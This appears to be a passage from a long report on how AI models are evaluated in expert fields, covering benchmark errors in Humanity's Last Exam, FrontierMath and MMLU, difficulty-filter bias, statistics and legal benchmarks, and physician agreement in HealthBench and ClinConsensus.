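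Tacit knowledge matters to people who assess whether AI could help someone misuse biology. A search engine can already find published facts, but a beginner with only published instructions may get stuck when an experiment fails. Until recently, the beginner would have needed an experienced colleague to work out why. A model that can diagnose the failure could help honest students but also the few people who intend harm, and a test of textbook biology would not measure this ability.

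Risk reports don't always distinguish formal from tacit knowledge. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a model called CWM, has a section on "Formal and Tacit Knowledge" that focuses on LitQA2, a part of LAB-Bench. LitQA2 questions usually depend on information from one particular paper. CWM and the models compared with it scored below experts on the other tests in that section, but did much better on LitQA2 when they had a tool for searching the relevant papers. Finding an answer in a paper is weak evidence of tacit knowledge.

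Even a good test of tacit knowledge measures only the model's advice. Both Laurent et al. and Sivakumar et al. acknowledge that their tests leave out the physical work. A question about a failed experiment already contains the relevant details, whereas a beginner would have to notice them, describe them to the model and then carry out the advice correctly.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable across its biology benchmarks. It also reports mixed changes from earlier models, so the latest release was not a large step forward in biology.

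### Errors that scientists found in answers about their own papers

Scientists are unusually well placed to judge answers about papers they wrote themselves. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had two scientists on their team write 68 questions about their own papers. Mixtral, a fairly small open model, answered them with the help of a program that searched the papers for relevant passages. The two scientists and a specialist in language models labelled the problems in each answer, and the team sorted them into 20 patterns in seven categories:

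- Incorrect answers, including partly correct ones.
- Hallucinations, such as invented terms, numbers or references.
- Incomplete answers.
- Misread questions.
- Synthesis problems, such as attributing one paper's findings to another.
- Formatting problems, such as wordiness or the wrong symbols in an equation.
- System failures, such as a search that misses the relevant passage.

A model hallucinated when a scientist asked it about "BVI noise", a sound that helicopter rotors make through blade-vortex interaction. It interpreted "BVI" as "Boundary Value Problem" and gave an explanation based on the wrong type of sound source. The explanation was internally consistent, so a reader from another field might have believed it.

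Another answer was accurate but incomplete. The model was asked how a team had tested a set of microphones before putting it into regular use. It described a test in which 8 of 185 microphones had problems, but left out an earlier one, which was the main test and the one from which the team learned most of what it did. The language-model specialist also noticed that something was missing, but the scientist knew what it was.

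The scientists' expertise in the subject added to the review but didn't make the specialist redundant. Across all the answers, the reviewers used 49 different labels, of which 20 were shared, 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the specialist. The scientists paid more attention to scholarly quality and to whether an answer would mislead a reader, while the specialist concentrated on how well the model extracted information.

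Martin-Boyle and colleagues then asked ten more scientists to question the system about their own papers. One asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, which control light by diffraction. The model described their properties and uses instead. Most of the answer was true, but in the scientist's words, "none of it is how they're made". Someone who checked each statement separately might have given this answer a high mark.

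The ten scientists first commented freely and then went through a checklist of possible errors. Without the checklist, all ten noticed incorrect or incomplete content, but only one noticed a false detail in a citation, and that scientist noticed because the mistake was in their own name. With the checklist, at least half of them found errors in citations. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the answers a second time, but experts clearly don't check everything by habit, and a checklist can remind them what to look for.

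Mixtral is far weaker than current models, so the study doesn't show how often a new model makes each kind of error. Its categories are still useful because each kind of error needs a different remedy. A fact-checker can correct a wrong number, but only someone who knows that a test took place can notice that it was left out.

### Consistency and the size of errors

Most benchmarks count how many answers are wrong, but not how wrong they are. Suppose two programs each calculate the pay of ten employees, and both get nine right:

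| | Correct | The one error | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 9 of 10 | $20 | $2 | $6 |
| Program B | 9 of 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $6,325 |

Both programs are 90% accurate, but no employer would think them equally good. The last column is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, used this measure to compare a model with professional statisticians. They drew on a 2016 competition in which each team had to write one script to analyse 7,700 datasets without seeing them first. The datasets imitated studies without random assignment to treatment, so treated and untreated people could differ in other ways. The script had to estimate the treatment's effect on the people who received it. The organisers had simulated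 the results, so they knew the true effect in every dataset.

Perrett and colleagues gave the competition's instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and collected 20 separate scripts. For each script they calculated:

RMSE = √( average of [ (estimated effect − true effect) / σ ]² )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in each dataset, a measure of how much the outcome varies. Dividing by it makes datasets with different units comparable. As a guide, statisticians often call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. The 20 scripts fell into four groups:

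| Result | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Did not run because of coding errors | 3 |
| Ran, but with an RMSE above 3 | 5 |
| Ran, without extreme errors, using the model's own code for the statistical method | 4 |
| Ran, with errors similar to those of mid-ranking human entries | 8 |

In the group with extreme errors, the RMSEs were about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion. The RMSEs from the nine teams of PhD-level statisticians varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.029. The model's best scripts did worse than the best human entries.

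The model would have scored 85% on a test that only checked whether the code ran. But a person who asked it for one script would have had a 40% chance of getting one that failed or was wildly wrong.

Perrett and colleagues also measured coverage, which is how often a script's 95% uncertainty intervals contained the true effect. A good script should produce short intervals with coverage of about 95%. One of the model's scripts came close to 95%, but only because its intervals were so wide, averaging more than 65 billion standard deviations, that they contained almost any possible number.

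The eight better scripts all used an existing, human-written R package for a method called causal forests. Most of the others tried to write a different method from scratch and made mistakes, such as giving some observations the wrong weight. None of the 20 used Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that has repeatedly done well on this type of problem. The model was much more reliable when it used tested code than when it wrote the statistics itself.

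The comparison may have favoured the statisticians. They had probably tried out their scripts before submitting them, whereas the model apparently had no chance to test its own, since three didn't run. A careful user could also have asked for several scripts and compared the estimates, which would have exposed the most extreme ones. Perrett and colleagues argue that improving the instructions would take statistical expertise, so the result would partly reflect the user's skill. That objection is less convincing for simple testing, which a program can do automatically.

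Codex 5.2 was the most advanced model available for this kind of work when Perrett and colleagues ran their study, but stronger ones have come out since. Newer models still differ in consistency on other tests. Artificial Analysis ran each of its scientific-image tasks three times and found that models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 103 of the 161 tasks all three times.

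### Comparisons with professionals' work

OpenAI's GDPval compares models' work with samples from people in knowledge-based occupations. According to Perrett and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.2 did at least as well as the human worker 74.9% of the time. But a closely related model lost to most of the statisticians in the 2016 competition, which someone who saw only the GDPval figure might not expect.

Both results can be correct. GDPval combines many tasks, while the competition was a single difficult statistics problem with hidden data. The two scores also treat failures differently. In GDPval, the model gets no credit for a comparison it loses, whether its work was slightly weaker than the human's or useless, so the score doesn't show whether the other 25.1% of its work included serious failures.

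The 74.9% also combines wins with ties. The model could have been better about 70% of the time and equal 5% of the time, or better 40% of the time and equal 35%. The difference would matter to an employer considering replacing a person's work with the model's.

### Finance, law and other professional tasks

*Xpertbench* reports scores for a subset of 245 of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 66.2%. Its developers put the average across models at about 55%, although the 14 models in their results average 53%. The scores differ much more between fields than between the three leading models:

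| Model | Overall | Finance | Law | Education | Engineering and applied sciences | Humanities and social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 73.3% | 65.5% | 58.0% | 49.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 84.7% | 64.8% | 59.3% | 42.8% | 80.6% |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 64.5% | 73.8% | 65.1% | 55.4% | 44.9% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 | 58.7% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 56.9% | 48.2% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.2% | 30.3% | 47.3% | 47.9% | 25.5% | 52.3% |

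All 14 models did worst in engineering and applied sciences. GPT-5.4 scored about twice as high in finance as in engineering, so its overall score would be a poor guide for a bank or an engineering firm. A high score on a generic benchmark would also hide this difference.

Part of the difference between fields may come from the rubrics. The published finance rubric mostly rewards facts, which a model with web search can look up. Models might score lower in a field whose rubrics gave more credit for interpretation, even if they were equally competent in it. The law scores of the three leading models are too close to rank. If the subset has the same mix of fields as the full test, it contains only about 39 law tasks.

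Newer models have closed much of the gap in finance, where GPT-5.4 scored 54 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Progress has been less steady in engineering, where OpenAI's scores fell from 48.2% for GPT-5 to 46.1% for GPT-5.2 and 42.8% for GPT-5.4. The newest models compared date from early 2026, and current ones may do better.

XpertBench also describes how the models fail. Some keep searching the web and collect so much irrelevant material that they lose track of the analysis. Others make a conceptual mistake early, and everything that follows depends on it. A short-answer test would show that the final answer was wrong, but not how the errors arose during a long task.

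XpertBench interprets its scores as evidence of an "expert-gap" between models and professionals. But it compares models only with one another, so the scores don't show whether the gap exists or how large it is. Professionals might fall well short of 100% on XpertBench, as physicians did on ClinConsensus.

### Long legal and financial documents

ExpertLongBench, the test that includes summaries of court cases, has tasks in nine fields. Ruan and colleagues calculate two measures from the comparison between each response and its human-written reference. Precision (P) is the share of points on which the reference supports everything in the response. Recall (R) is the share on which the response includes everything in the reference. The final score combines them:

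F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a court ordered a company to pay damages and change its hiring policy. A summary that mentions only the damages has high precision but lower recall, because it omits the policy change. A summary that mentions both orders but also invents an apology has high recall but lower precision. A model with 20% precision and 40% recall would have an F1 score of about 27%.

The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 26.8% across the tasks, yet models produced some content for more than 67% of the checklist points. Their responses often covered what a professional would look for, but the information was wrong or incomplete. A reader who skimmed one for the right topics could easily think it was sound.

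The hardest task was to write a statement of facts, the part of a legal document that sets out what happened in a case. The model had to draw on an average of about 187,000 tokens of material, and the human-written versions were about 5,000 tokens long. Every model scored below 8%. MMLU was close to saturation by then, but it doesn't require models to assemble an account from so many documents.

Larger models weren't always better. GPT-4o mini scored 16.5% on summaries of court cases, while GPT-4o scored 13.2%. Mistral Nemo, one of the smaller models in the comparison, had the best score (50.8%) in the finance task, which used companies' reports on environmental, social and governance issues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 33.1% on the same task.

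On the finance task, models that covered more of the checklist tended to score lower. Ruan and colleagues think the layout of the reports shows models which topics to include, but that the reports contain too much information for models to identify what matters most to investors and other stakeholders.

These scores probably understate how useful the models are. Two good lawyers might choose different details for the same summary, and the second would lose points for disagreeing with the first. The newest model tested came out in early 2025, so the low scores show weaknesses that MMLU had missed at that time but provide little evidence of how today's models would handle the same documents.

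## How often are experts' answer keys wrong?

When an answer key is wrong, models lose points for correct answers and gain them for repeating the writer's mistake. Since 2025, several groups have re-checked the keys of well-known tests. Their estimates of the share of flawed questions range from about 3% to 60%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between tests, but the groups also differed in what they counted as a flaw and which questions they checked.

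### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse examined the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent specialists and one of the AI agents it builds to search the scientific literature. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, published papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers (FutureHouse gave 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points) and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

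One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have ever made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Another question asks how long a single-dose ampoule stays usable after opening in a sterile environment. The answer in the key is one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the American pharmacy standard as allowing the hour only for vials, so staff would have to use an ampoule immediately.

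FutureHouse blamed the errors on the difficulty filter and the organisers' decision not to make reviewers verify long solutions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a vetted subset of the questions.

The organisers had made their own estimate before the exam came out. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from leading American universities solved the questions in full. When a student reported an error, the student, the organisers and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble, such as those that relied on rounded numbers. From the second audit, they estimated that experts would dispute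 15.4% of the public questions. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

In response to FutureHouse, the organisers reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. When one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result.

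They gave several reasons for using more than one reviewer. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Some answers came from the contributors' own experiments, so a literature search might not find them. And some multiple-choice questions asked only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers had looked for a source that proved it.

The last reply applies to one of the questions FutureHouse criticised, about what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating. The keyed answer is nectar, for which FutureHouse found no good source. But three of the basic options name species found only in New Zealand, which has no snakeflies, so a candidate could nearly reach the answer by elimination.

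The reply about unpublished experiments is less reassuring, because if only one laboratory can check an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether a model that disagrees with it is wrong. The organisers also gave each question's author a say in whether it was wrong, and authors may defend their own work. Still, the two sides' results are closer than the headlines suggested. Most of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how many experts have to object, and even the organisers' 15.4% would mean about 385 disputed questions out of 2,500.

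### Revising the exam question by question

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists checked each question, its answer and the written solution, and several models attempted it eight times. Alibaba's experts then judged each question. When one looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined them.

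| Result | Questions | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed unchanged | 668 | 27% | Experts found the question and answer sound |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% | Experts corrected the question, the answer or the written solution |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% | Experts could not establish whether the question was sound |

The last two rows add up to 73% of the exam, but they include questions whose answer keys were right. "Uncertain" means the team lacked the expertise or evidence to decide, or its experts disagreed. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought it could settle what was correct. Doubtful questions in the humanities therefore stayed uncertain, whether or not their keys were right. Many repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score.

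One corrected key was for a question about a patient with a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original key listed the site of the damage as the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. The correct answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

Another correction is easier to dispute. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because chips can produce tiny numerical differences between the two runs. The corrected answer is always, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware might prefer the original.

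Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. Scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on items where the team had changed the question or the answer. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14.4% to 52.5% on the changed items.

Dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on the changed questions gives a rough estimate of the share of questions with flaws that affected scores. This ratio equals the share the team changed if the model's results on the unchanged questions stayed the same. It is 26% for GPT-5.2 (9.95/38.04) and between 24% and 29% for the other models. Not all of these questions had wrong keys, since some repairs only fixed notation that made a question hard to read. But the uncertain questions may contain further errors.

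The score gains after the repairs are harder to interpret because models suggested corrections, and their fluent derivations may have persuaded the experts. A repaired key that is biased towards models' answers would raise scores even if the original key had been right.

### The physics questions that a model always failed

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a team of professors and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, focused on questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. These made up 98 of the 202 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team found a defective question or answer key in 86 cases, a grading mistake in 4, and a real error by the model in 8.

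They applied the same method to samples from three tests that used existing exercises or problems proposed by students. For two other expert-written tests, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they checked questions whether or not the model had failed them.

| Test | Who wrote the questions | Questions in the study | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Physics students | 100 | At least 13% |
| UGPhysics | Writers of existing exercises | 100 | At least 18% |
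| PRISM-Physics | Writers of existing exercises | 100 | At least 26% |
| CritPt | Physicists | 56 | 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | Specialists | 202 | At least 43% |
| CMT-Benchmark | Physicists | 50 | 60% |

The expert-written tests had more flaws in this study, but the experts' knowledge is unlikely to be the cause. Their questions are new and harder, whereas students and teachers may have been finding errors in the older exercises for years. The three lowest figures are also minimums, because the auditors would have missed any flawed question where the model's answer happened to match the key.

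Many of the flaws were missing assumptions rather than wrong calculations. A CritPt question on calculating the energy of a system of quantum spins did not specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four. The author probably had one convention in mind and didn't notice the omission. A specialist who used the other convention would be marked wrong.

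After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The team removed the 86 defective questions instead of repairing them, and removing 86 questions on which the model scored zero would by itself raise 47.3% to about 82%. The size of the rise is therefore not independent evidence that the model is good at physics. The corrected score is only as reliable as the physicists' verdicts, which they reached after reading the model's answers.

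CMT-Benchmark is a better test because the team repaired 29 questions and removed only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on it rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading procedure.

Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on 70 CritPt questions. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers, so their physicists worked out their own. With these answers and the original wording, the model scored 82.6% on 56 of the questions. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how the two evaluations marked responses, but they can't rule out errors in the official key without seeing it.

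With better answer keys, the remaining failures are better evidence of what the model gets wrong. In one question from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, but each time the model added their reciprocals. A few mistakes like this would have been hard to find among the dozens of defective questions in the original materials.

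### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

A difficulty filter removes many sound questions but very few with wrong answer keys, because a model that correctly answers a question whose key is wrong is marked as having failed.

Suppose that 5% of the questions people submit have wrong keys. The models always fail these, and they also fail 10% of the sound questions. The filter then keeps the whole 5% with wrong keys, plus 10% of the other 95%, which is 9.5%. The share of wrong keys among the questions it keeps is:

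0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095) = 34%

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a careful group of writers could end up with a poor test. In general, if w is the share of submissions with wrong keys and f is the share of sound questions that the models fail, the share of wrong keys after filtering is w / (w + (1 − w)f). The result depends heavily on f:

| Sound questions that the models fail | Wrong keys before the filter | Wrong keys after the filter |
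|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 34% |
| 2% | 5% | 72% |

Stronger models therefore make the problem worse, unless writers also produce harder questions. In Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of attempts to submit a question got past the models. If 15% to 29% of those had wrong keys, those wrong keys would make up only 3% to 6% of all attempts. This assumes that human reviewers later removed sound and flawed questions at the same rate.

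Real filters do slightly less harm than the formula suggests. A model can match a wrong key by chance or by making the same mistake as the writer. A conscientious writer who sees six models agree on a different answer may recheck the key. But the contest rewarded questions that models failed, which gave contributors a reason to accept the result.

The revised exam shows signs of this effect. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the questions that Zhai and colleagues had corrected, but only about 24% on the rest, based on the shares calculated above. The filter would have removed an easy question with a correct key but could have kept one with a wrong key, and correcting the key made that question easy again. Models also helped with the repairs, which could explain some of the difference.

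Faulty questions in an unfiltered test are also more common among the ones a model fails. *UGMathBench* (2025) tests undergraduate mathematics with several versions of each problem. Its developers checked 100 problems on which OpenAI's o1-mini had failed at least one version, and found that 19 of the 300 versions (6.3%) were unusable. They estimated the rate for the whole test at about 2.7%. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faulty questions account for a larger share of their failures. If a model scores 90% on a test where 5% of the keys are wrong, about half of its apparent failures are due to errors in the test.

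### Bias against the models used as the filter

The filter also treats models unequally. Imagine 100 questions, all with correct keys, and two equally good models, A and B. Both can answer 40, only A can answer another 20, only B another 20, and neither can answer the last 20, so each model scores 60%.

If the test keeps only the 40 questions that A fails, A scores zero, while B still answers 20 correctly and scores 50%. B looks far better, although the two models are equal. In practice A would score a little above zero, because models don't give the same answer every time. The bias is smaller when the two models are more alike, because they usually fail the same questions.

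HealthBench Professional uses a milder form of this selection. From a pool of 15,079 candidates, OpenAI favoured conversations that were difficult for its own recent models. This should lower the scores of OpenAI's models relative to other models, so GPT-5.4's narrow lead over Claude Opus 4.7 might have been larger on a random selection. The physicians who took the test also had an advantage, because the conversations were not chosen for being hard for physicians.

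The size of the bias is unknown. It may be small, because conversations that are difficult for one company's models are often difficult for other companies' models, and OpenAI also kept some easier conversations. To measure the bias, someone would have to run the same models on a random sample of the candidate conversations.

An audit can create the opposite bias. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues removed flawed questions only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed them. Flawed questions that only other models had failed stayed in. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0%. Afterwards they scored 78.7% and 75.7%, and some of GPT-5.6-Sol's lead may come from the choice of questions to check.

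### Error rates in generic tests and in FrontierMath

Generic tests contain errors too. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema, Leang and colleagues re-annotated 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, to create MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. The error rate varied widely by subject and reached 57% in the virology questions they examined, so a low average error rate can hide a subject where the scores mean little.

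*ASyMOB* (2025) cites rates of up to 5% to 10% for mistaken labels and formatting errors in existing mathematics tests. Some of these errors are trivial to a human reader. In one olympiad problem, the correct answer is ½√x, but the stored answer has a comma between the ½ and the √x, so a program comparing the two would reject a correct response.

Error rates can be high even on tests without research-level questions. BIRD measures whether models can turn plain-English questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 randomly chosen BIRD tasks, 68 of which (34%) were wrong. BIRD's developers had issued an update in November 2025 after their own manual review, but it changed only 21 of those 68 tasks.

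The first estimate of a benchmark's error rate can be far too low, as it was for FrontierMath. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, but checking them thoroughly is slow because a typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve and the hardest take days. At the original release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, it reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, it put the figure at 42% in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

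The early estimate had affected conclusions about what models could do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) combined well over 100 runs of different models on the three easier tiers. Together, the runs solved 57% of the problems, and the author estimated that further attempts would raise this to 70% at most. Allowing 10% for errors left about 20% of the problems that seemed to be beyond the models of the time.

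The later review found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers. About 57% had no known error, and models had between them already solved the same share. If no model could match a flawed key, models had solved nearly every sound problem by October 2025, and the supposed 20% out of reach did not exist. The match may be partly a coincidence, because a model could have guessed the intended reading of some ambiguous problems. But an error rate this high is enough to overturn the original conclusion.

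### The highest attainable score

Wrong keys put a limit on what even a perfect model can score. If e is the share of questions with wrong keys, a is the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m is how often it matches a wrong key, then:

score = a(1 − e) + me

A perfect model has a = 1. If it never matches a wrong key, m is 0 and its highest score is 1 − e.

| Test | Estimated share of flawed questions | Highest score if no response matches a flawed key |
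|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, organisers' estimate | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology, FutureHouse's estimate | 29% | 71% |
| BIRD | 34% | 66% |
| FrontierMath before correction | 42% | 58% |

These limits are approximate because some flawed questions are only ambiguous, and a model can still match the key by guessing what the writer meant. A score above the limit may also mean that the model saw the test during training and memorised the wrong keys along with the right ones.

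Wrong keys also shrink the differences between models' scores. If two models answer 80% and 70% of the sound questions correctly, and 30% of the keys are wrong, they will score 56% and 49%. The gap falls from ten points to seven, but the order stays the same. Corrections to real tests have had roughly the effect this predicts. FrontierMath's corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. In the comparison by Zhai and colleagues, no model overtook another after the revision. Wrong keys are therefore a bigger problem for measuring how capable a model is than for finding out which model is better.

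GPQA Diamond shows that expert-written keys can be much more accurate. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on its 198 questions, so at most about seven of the keys are wrong, unless the model matched some wrong keys by luck or from memory. Having other specialists answer each question first probably caught many of the mistakes.

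## How far do experts agree with one another?

When specialists disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam, they could often settle the matter by finding a paper or redoing a calculation. Rubric criteria may leave more to judgment. For example, if a criterion requires a response to explain when a patient should seek urgent care, two competent doctors can disagree about whether the explanation is good enough.

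### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

HealthBench includes physicians' verdicts on models' responses. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 of them, from 186 physicians. Each case consisted of a conversation, a response and one criterion, and at least two physicians decided separately whether the response met the criterion. They marked it as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

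These figures are enough to work out an approximate kappa. Two physicians who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would both say it in 59.3% of cases (0.77 × 0.77). They would both say "not met" in another 5.3% (0.23 × 0.23), which makes 64.6% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore:

κ ≈ (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

This looks much worse than 77.5% because most of the raw agreement would be expected by chance. Physicians could have exceeded chance agreement by at most 35.4 percentage points, and they exceeded it by about 13. The same figures imply that a second physician agreed about 85% of the time when the first said "met", but only about 51% of the time when the first said "not met". Physicians therefore agreed much less about failures, which a safety test is supposed to find.

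A more even split of verdicts would have given a higher kappa. In *NPCBench* (2026), a test on a cancer of the upper throat, physicians marked 45% of 1,013 criteria as met. At that rate, raw agreement of 77.5% would give a kappa of about 0.55. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme case. Two clinicians judged whether GPT-5.2 had labelled 80 health queries reasonably. They agreed on 92% to 95% of them, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18 because both approved nearly all the labels. A low kappa can mean that experts disagree, or just that the sample contained few bad examples.

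### Where the variation comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas then used variance decomposition to divide the variation in verdicts, scored 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", among its possible sources. The physician would account for a large share of the variation if some physicians were much stricter than others, as would the criterion if some criteria were much easier to meet.

| Source of variation in the verdicts | Share |
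|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% |
| The criterion | 15.8% |
| Unexplained, at the level of the case | 81.8% |

The physician's share corresponds to a typical difference of about 7 percentage points from the average rate of saying "met", compared with about 17 points for criteria. Seven physicians had unusual marking habits, but removing their verdicts lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points, so a few harsh or lenient graders are not a serious problem for HealthBench.

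Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as case-specific disagreement. This overstates the disagreement, because their calculation doesn't separate out response quality. Even if physicians always agreed, some responses would meet a criterion and others wouldn't, and that variation would also count as unexplained.

The disagreement rate gives a rough way to divide the 81.8%. The variance between two physicians' verdicts on the same case is, on average, half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, which is about 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness leaves about 60% as disagreement specific to the case, still by far the largest part. The rest of the 81.8%, about 22 percentage points, reflects differences between responses that physicians agree on.

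### Which cases divide physicians

For some of the conversations, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether there was any uncertainty and what kind. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 8,526 cases on this basis:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

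Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement (the ratio of disagreements to agreements) by 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever without giving the child's age, and the model suggests rest and fluids. A physician who assumes the child is ten may accept this, but one who assumes the child is a newborn will want the child seen at once. When medicine has no settled answer, though, physicians may easily agree that a good response should say so.

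The type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Even so, if the cases in the last row had caused no more disagreement than those in the first, the overall rate for this group would have been nearly a third lower (13% instead of 19%), assuming that the missing information caused the difference. Test writers could supply the missing facts, except when testing whether models ask for them.

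Physicians also disagreed more about middling responses than about clearly good or bad ones. This is partly automatic, because a response that divides physicians gets a middling score. The pattern was weaker, but still present, when Borgohain and Mariathas estimated a response's quality without using the case in question.

The other features examined predicted disagreement poorly. The criterion accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. No two medical specialties differed reliably in disagreement rates, and a statistical model that used features such as response length did only slightly better than chance. A benchmark's developers would therefore have trouble finding the disputed cases without asking several physicians.

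The main limitation is that 94% of the cases had only two graders. When two physicians disagree, the data can't show whether the profession is evenly divided or one of them holds an unusual view. Even if 90% of physicians would grade a criterion as "met", two chosen at random would disagree 18% of the time. Two physicians who agree could also both belong to a narrow majority.

No physician graded the same case twice either, so some disagreements may be slips that the same person would correct on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

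### Agreement between two groups in ClinConsensus

The Chinese benchmark ClinConsensus offers a comparison on a similar task. Two separate groups of physicians judged the same responses from 11 models to 250 cases, with 30 criteria per case, which gave 82,500 matched decisions per group. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" however common each one is:

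F1(met) = 2a / (2a + d)

F1(not met) = 2b / (2b + d)

macro-F1 = [F1(met) + F1(not met)] / 2

Here, a is the number of criteria both groups marked as met, b is the number both marked as not met, and d is the number on which they disagreed. Suppose two groups judge 100 criteria, agree that a response met 70 and failed 10, and disagree on 20. Raw agreement is 80%, but F1 is 0.875 for "met" and 0.50 for "not met", so macro-F1 is only 0.69. Macro-F1 is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for random verdicts.

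The mean macro-F1 in ClinConsensus was 0.772, ranging from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's responses to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's. The HealthBench figures imply a macro-F1 of about 0.68. The two groups in ClinConsensus said "met" at similar rates (51% and 54%). If the rates were equal, kappa would be twice the macro-F1 minus 1, so 0.772 corresponds to a kappa of approximately 0.54.

Raw agreement in ClinConsensus works out at about 77%, almost the same as in HealthBench. ClinConsensus has a higher kappa because its judgments are split more evenly between "met" and "not met", so the higher kappa doesn't show that the Chinese physicians were more careful or had better criteria.

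One disputed case in ClinConsensus concerned a patient with diabetes, high blood pressure, chest tightness and near-fainting. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible overview and identified the warning signs, but the groups agreed poorly about its response, with a macro-F1 of only 0.253. Many of the disputed criteria called for specific instructions, such as when to seek emergency care. Some physicians gave credit for general advice that implied these instructions, and others didn't. On the same case, the groups agreed closely about Grok 4.1 Fast's response, with a macro-F1 of 0.921.

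### How the task affects agreement

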